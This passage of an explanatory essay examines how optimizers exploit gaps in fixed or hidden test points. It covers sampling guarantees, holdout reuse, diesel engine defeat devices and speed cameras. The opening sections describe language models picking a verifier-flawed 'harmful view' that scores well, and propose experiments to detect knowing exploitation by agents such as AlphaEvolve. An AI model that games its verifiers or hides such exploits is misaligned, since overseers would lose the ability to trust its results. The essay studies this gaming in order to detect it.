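The models could usually avoid the harmful view when the instruction gave them a reason to, so their errors under the other instructions weren't simply due to an inability to tell the views apart. Unlike these models, Tang's optimizers had no way to express distrust in a score.

The models' answers about trust don't show that the models had the flaw in mind when they chose the harmful view. The question came in a separate prompt and may have led them to make a judgement they hadn't made while choosing. Oikonomou and Raonic say that these answers don't measure beliefs or intent.

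The models may also have distrusted the view just because its misfit of 95% stands out in the table, without understanding that seven samples are too few for the test functions. Opus named this view least trustworthy in 188 of the 216 cases, but the view's verdict was wrong in only 180, so Opus distrusted it in at least eight cases where it was right. With seven samples, the misfit was only slightly better than chance at separating false rejections from correct ones.

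The instructions explain much of the rest. A model told to maximize a score listed in a table only has to find the largest number, and one told to report missing physics will naturally pick a view that shows some. The models had to choose one of the twelve views and couldn't add a warning, so a model would have given the same reply whether or not it noticed the problem. The instruction "Be decisive" is closer to what a user might ask for, and it led to only 13 or 14 errors.

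### A test for knowing exploitation

In a better experiment, the researchers would tell the agent how the score works, which integration method the verifier uses and what the views contain, but hide the score and verdict each view would produce. To pick the harmful view reliably, the agent would then have to work out that sampling fast waves at too few points creates a false misfit.

The researchers could then change the verifier so that it integrates the fast waves accurately from seven samples, and describe the change to the agent. An agent that picks this view out of habit would keep choosing it, while one that knows why it scored well would stop or look for another view with the same weakness. Letting the agent attach a comment would show whether it discloses the problem, which it might not do even if it knows about it.

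For AlphaEvolve, the researchers could shift the verifier's grid by half a step, show the language model the new code, and examine the first function it writes before any program runs or any new score comes back. An optimizer that starts from scratch can also find the new gaps, but only by trying candidates and comparing their scores. If the first function violates the required condition exactly between the new grid points, and this happens each time the grid moves, the language model must have used information about which points the verifier checks.

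## Do random or undisclosed test points close the gap?

A fixed grid leaves the same gaps on every attempt. A tester can instead draw the test points at random or keep them secret. How much this helps depends on what information about the points is available to the optimizer. The optimizer may finish its design before the tester draws the points, have access to the points while it works, or get information about hidden points from repeated test results.

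### Testing a finished design

Suppose a fraction p of the range is unsafe. Each random point lands in the safe part with probability 1 − p, so N independent points all miss the unsafe part with probability

(1 − p)^N

If 0.1% of a robot's movement is unsafe, a check at 1,000 random instants misses the unsafe part 37% of the time. The chance of missing it falls to 5% with 3,000 instants and to one in a million with 13,800.

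The number of inputs doesn't appear in the formula, so random testing avoids the enormous grids that neural networks would need. But with many inputs, a violation can fill a much smaller share of the input space. If it covers a tenth of the range of each of five inputs, it fills 0.001% of the input space, and 1,000 random points miss it 99% of the time. This is why 150 million random simulations of ACAS Xu could miss the collisions with slow intruders that Bak and Tran's search found.

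For a finished design, evenly spaced points are sometimes better than random ones. A tiny drone that flies at 10 m/s through a pole 20 cm thick is inside it for 0.02 seconds. In a ten-second flight, 1,000 evenly spaced samples always catch this, while 1,000 random ones miss it 14% of the time. Evenly spaced points do badly when a violation repeats at the same interval as the samples. Suppose the clearance is cos(2πt/D), which is negative half the time. Samples D apart all measure the same clearance, so even with a random start, they have a 50% chance of missing the violation, however many there are. Ten independent random points have about a one in a thousand chance of all missing it.

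A tester can get both advantages by dividing the range into N equal intervals and drawing one random point in each. If the unsafe fractions of the intervals are p₁ to p_N, the probability of missing everything is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N)

These factors average 1 − p. A product of non-negative numbers with a fixed average is largest when they are all equal, so this probability is at most (1 − p)^N. With 0.01-second intervals, the method always catches the drone, because the 0.02 seconds it spends inside the pole must include at least one whole interval.

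All of this assumes that the design can't change after the test points are drawn. If an optimizer is given the points before the design is fixed, they are a finite list of constraints, and the relaxation argument applies to them as it does to a grid.

### Points that the optimizer sees

Giuseppe Calafiore, Marco Campi and Simone Garatti showed that random points can still provide a guarantee in that case. *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2013) summarizes their *scenario approach*, in which the optimizer finds the design with the lowest objective value among those that obey the rule at N random points. The theory bounds the design's *risk*, the probability that the design breaks the rule at one further random point.

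The basic result is for convex problems. In these, if two designs both obey the rule at some point, so does any design partway between them. Suppose the design has d adjustable numbers, and the user wants a risk of at most ε, with a probability of at most β that the guarantee fails. It is enough to use

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d)

For a risk of 1%, a failure probability of one in a million and 20 variables, this bound gives about 6,800 points. Testing a finished design to the same standard takes 1,375 points. The bound holds for any distribution of the points (*Distributed Random Convex Programming via Constraints Consensus*, 2012).

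### Why the number of variables matters

If a builder makes a doorway just high enough for N randomly chosen people to walk through without ducking, the tallest of them determines its height. Removing anyone else from the group would not change it. *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (2019) calls a constraint whose removal changes the solution a *support constraint*, and here that is the tallest person. The next randomly chosen person has to duck only if they are taller than all N, which has a probability of 1/(N + 1).

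If the builder also makes the doorway as narrow as possible, the widest person determines its width. The design now has up to two support constraints, so the probability that the next person doesn't fit is at most 2/(N + 1).

In general, a convex problem with d variables has at most d support constraints. If one of N + 1 random points is set aside, the design based on the other N can break the rule at that point only if the point is a support constraint for the full set. At most d of the N + 1 points are, and each was equally likely to be set aside, so the average risk is at most d/(N + 1). With 20 variables and 6,800 points, that is about 0.3%. The scenario formula requires more points than a 1% limit on average risk would, because it must keep the risk below 1% in all but one in a million draws.

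### What changes without convexity

In a non-convex problem, an optimizer that controls a single variable can find an unsafe design that passes at many test points. Suppose the clearance is cos(kt) and the optimizer chooses only the frequency k. For a high frequency picked at random, the clearance has about a 50% chance of being positive at each test instant, so about one such frequency in a million passes at 20 random instants. An optimizer that tries several million frequencies will probably find one that passes, and that design is unsafe about half the time. In a convex problem with one variable and 20 random points, the design would be unsafe less than 5% of the time on average.

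A limit on the machine's speed would rule out the highest frequencies. Another way to get a guarantee is to count the possible designs. If the optimizer has to choose from K designs that exist before the draw, the probability that any design with a risk above ε passes all N points is at most K(1 − ε)^N. It is therefore enough to use

N ≥ (ln K + ln(1/β))/ε

With the same 1% risk and one-in-a-million failure probability, a million designs require about 2,800 points. Twenty variables with 100 settings each allow 10⁴⁰ designs, but these require only about 10,600 points, because the required number grows with the logarithm of the number of designs.

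Other methods calculate the risk after the optimizer has finished. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) describes a bound that depends on the *complexity* of the solution, which is roughly the smallest number of sampled constraints that would produce the same design. Finding these constraints may require removing points one at a time and re-solving the non-convex problem each time. *Scen-Opt* (2026), a software toolbox, automates the calculation for convex problems.

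*A Scenario Approach to the Robustness of Nonconvex–Nonconcave Minimax Problems* (Peng, Chen and Johansson, 2025) studies problems in which one player minimizes a quantity that another maximizes. It identifies a fundamental obstacle to a tight bound when the players' options form a non-convex set, and proves a looser bound for that case.

### A small unsafe fraction can still be serious

These results bound how much of the range is unsafe, but not how bad the violations are. A robot that breaks the rule 1% of the time might come a millimetre too close to a person or hit them at full speed.

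A Lipschitz constant can convert a limit on the unsafe fraction into a limit on the depth of a violation. If the clearance changes by at most L per second, a violation of depth δ in the middle of a movement lasts at least 2δ/L. For a ten-second movement with L = 2 m/s, an unsafe fraction of 0.1% is 0.01 seconds, so the violation can be at most 1 cm deep. With more inputs, the same fraction allows much deeper violations. If there are five inputs, each on a scale from 0 to 1, a violation can extend over a quarter of each scale and still fill only 0.1% of the range. Its depth can then reach an eighth of the most that the clearance can change across the whole range.

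The unsafe fraction also depends on how the tester draws the points. Suppose a truck engine pollutes too much only between 95 and 100 km/h, and the tester draws speeds evenly between 0 and 100 km/h. The measured risk is 5%, but a long-distance truck may spend most of its day in that 95–100 km/h range.

### What repeated tests reveal

Hidden points protect against an optimizer only while it knows nothing about them, and every test result can reveal something. Suppose a regulator has 20 secret engine speeds and tells the manufacturer only whether each engine passes at all of them. The manufacturer can find the gaps as follows:

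1. Divide the range of speeds into 100 bands.
2. Submit an engine that is dirty only in the first band. If it passes, that band contains no test point.
3. Do the same for each of the other bands.
4. Build an engine that is dirty in every band that passed.

At least 80 bands contain no test point, so the final engine passes even though it is dirty in at least 80% of the range. It would almost certainly fail a test at 20 new random points. An optimizer can produce a similar engine without planning to, by keeping every change that saves fuel and still passes.

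Machine learning researchers have the same problem with a *holdout set*, the hidden data on which they test their models. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) warns that repeated use can easily lead to models that fit the holdout set itself. The safest remedy is to draw new points every round, but that takes a lot of data. Estimating the error rates of 100 successive models to within one percentage point, with 99% confidence, takes about 5 million test points, according to a formula in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019). If no model depended on earlier results, a single set of 50,000 would be enough for all of them.

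A tester can also reveal less to the optimizer. If the optimizer receives only "pass" or "fail" in each of 100 rounds, there are at most 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of answers, so it must end up with one of at most 2¹⁰⁰ designs. The counting formula then gives about 8,300 points for a risk of 1% and a failure probability of one in a million. If testing stops at the first pass, every earlier answer is "fail", so the optimizer can submit only one possible design in each round, or 100 in all, and about 1,840 points are enough. A score reveals more than a pass or fail, and a list of the failed points reveals even more.

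*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* presents a method for testing against the same data many more times. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) explains that this method still reveals a little about the hidden points whenever someone tests a hypothesis that fits only the data used to develop it. The number of such hypotheses the method can handle grows with the square of the number of hidden points.

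### Truck engines and a known test

Manufacturers of diesel truck engines are human optimizers, and in the 1990s they knew exactly how the US government would test their engines. Each engine ran through a fixed sequence of changing speeds and loads that simulated stop-and-go city driving, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. The gap was therefore highway cruising, which the test barely covered.

In 1998, the US government settled with seven diesel engine manufacturers. Its complaints, which the Federal Register (1998) summarizes, alleged that the engines' software timed fuel injection differently on the road than in the test, where the timing controlled nitrogen oxides, and that the companies hadn't adequately disclosed this. According to EPA's *Caterpillar, Inc. Diesel Engines Settlement*, the companies had sold 1.3 million such engines, which emitted up to three times the permitted level of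 nitrogen oxides, and the penalties came to $83.4 million. EPA's *Control of Emissions of Air Pollution* (2000) estimates the excess at 1.3 million tons in 1998 alone, about 5% of national emissions.

TTNews' *'EPA Betrayed Us'* reports that the manufacturers denied breaking the law and said the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had known. An engineer who minimized fuel use subject only to the official test could arrive at similar settings without intending to evade anything. But the manufacturers' defence suggests they knew how their engines behaved outside the test.

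### Points chosen by the tester

Europe introduced an emissions test that runs engines at steady speeds and loads, leaving gaps between the test points. The European Union's *Directive 2005/55/EC* (2005) lists 13 modes: idling, plus every combination of three engine speeds and four loads. A manufacturer could design an engine to run clean at those points but pollute more between them.

To prevent this, the testing laboratory chooses three more points and measures nitrogen oxides there immediately after the thirteenth mode. Under the European Union's *Directive 1999/96/EC* (1999), which introduced the rule, each result may be at most 10% above the value interpolated from the surrounding modes. For example, if the four surrounding modes give 4, 5, 5 and 6 grams per kilowatt-hour, the interpolated value in the middle is 5 and the limit is 5.5.

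If the laboratory picks three points at random, they will all miss a dirty region that covers half the area about one time in eight, and one that covers a tenth of the area 73% of the time. But a manufacturer that used the smaller region in 20 types of engine would have only a 0.2% chance of all 20 passing.

EPA adopted much the same test for engines from 2007 onwards and called the extra points "mystery points". But according to eCFR, the current rules require EPA to tell the manufacturer in writing, before the test, which points it has chosen. Advance notice does little harm if the engine can no longer change, but a manufacturer can change software quickly. The rules also exempt engines certified to a limit below 1.5 grams of nitrogen oxides per horsepower-hour from the extra points. This exempts engines certified to the pre-2027 standard, which ICCT (2023) gives as 0.2 grams.

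Keeping the test points secret doesn't help if the software can detect that a test is under way, because it can then reduce emissions at every point until the test ends. Both the European directive and US law therefore ban such "defeat devices".

### Covering a region instead of points

The US rules of 2000 also set a limit for a whole region of speeds and loads, the *not-to-exceed zone*. It covers most operation above a certain engine speed and at 30% or more of the engine's maximum torque and power. Anywhere in the zone, emissions averaged over at least 30 seconds may not exceed 1.25 times the standard. EPA can test this on the road during any normal driving, so the manufacturer can't prepare for a particular test sequence.

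The tester still measures only a sample of possible drives, and the zone doesn't cover all driving. A truck in city traffic often leaves the zone within 30 seconds. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) also let manufacturers ask EPA to restrict testing in a region that accounted for less than 5% of their engines' operation. DieselNet reports that less than 10% of typical driving data counted as a valid test, and that low-load driving, mostly outside the zone, could produce more than half of a truck's nitrogen oxides in a working day.

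For engines from model year 2027, the United States is replacing the zone with averages over time windows that move along the drive, which ICCT explains cover a much wider range of driving. In July 2026, EPA proposed easing parts of the 2027 rules. Its *Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties* (2026) lists changes to warranties, useful-life requirements and penalties, but none to the windows.

### Fixed cameras and average speed

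Drivers who brake for a fixed speed camera and then speed up again lose little time. Suppose the limit is 100 km/h and a driver prefers 120. Obeying the limit for 6 km adds 36 seconds to the trip, while slowing to 100 only for the 500 metres around a camera adds 3 seconds.

Average-speed control, or *section control*, uses two cameras to time each car over the whole stretch. Here, a car that covers the 6 km in less than 216 seconds has broken the limit. A driver can still do 120 km/h for the first 3 km, but then has to average less than 86 km/h for the rest. This control doesn't prevent speeding at every instant, because a slow stretch can cancel out a fast one. But it removes the main reason for speeding, since the driver can't arrive any earlier. (A driver who stops at a rest area between the cameras can still speed without being caught.)

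SWOV's *How effective are speed cameras and average speed checks?* gives results from two reviews of international research. TØI's *Speed cameras reduce the number of severe accidents by half* gives Norwegian results for fixed cameras, and Høye's *Evaluation of the crash effects of section control* (2014) gives them for average-speed control at 14 sites.

| Change in | Fixed cameras | Average-speed control |
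|---|---|---|
| All crashes, international | −19% | −30% |
| Serious and fatal crashes, international | −21% | −56% |
| Injury crashes, Norway | −22% | −12% to −22% |
| People killed or severely injured, Norway | −24% (not statistically significant) | −49% to −54% |

Average-speed control has a larger effect than fixed cameras on serious crashes, though not on injury crashes in Norway. The comparison is indirect, because the two were used on different roads, and the evidence on average-speed control is limited. *Speed cameras, section control, and kangaroo jumps*, a meta-analysis, found only four studies of it, compared with 15 of fixed cameras.

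Fixed cameras and average-speed control also differ in how far their effects reach. The Norwegian figures for fixed cameras cover the road from 100 metres before the camera to 1 km after it. When TØI extended the stretch to 3 km after the camera, the effect was no longer statistically significant. With average-speed control, the reduction applied to the whole road between the two cameras, and injury crashes also fell by 46% in the 3 km beyond it.

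Unpredictable checks can also influence drivers where there are no fixed cameras. The European Commission (2021) considers police patrols a good alternative where crashes are scattered, provided the police randomize their operations and cover a large part of the road network.
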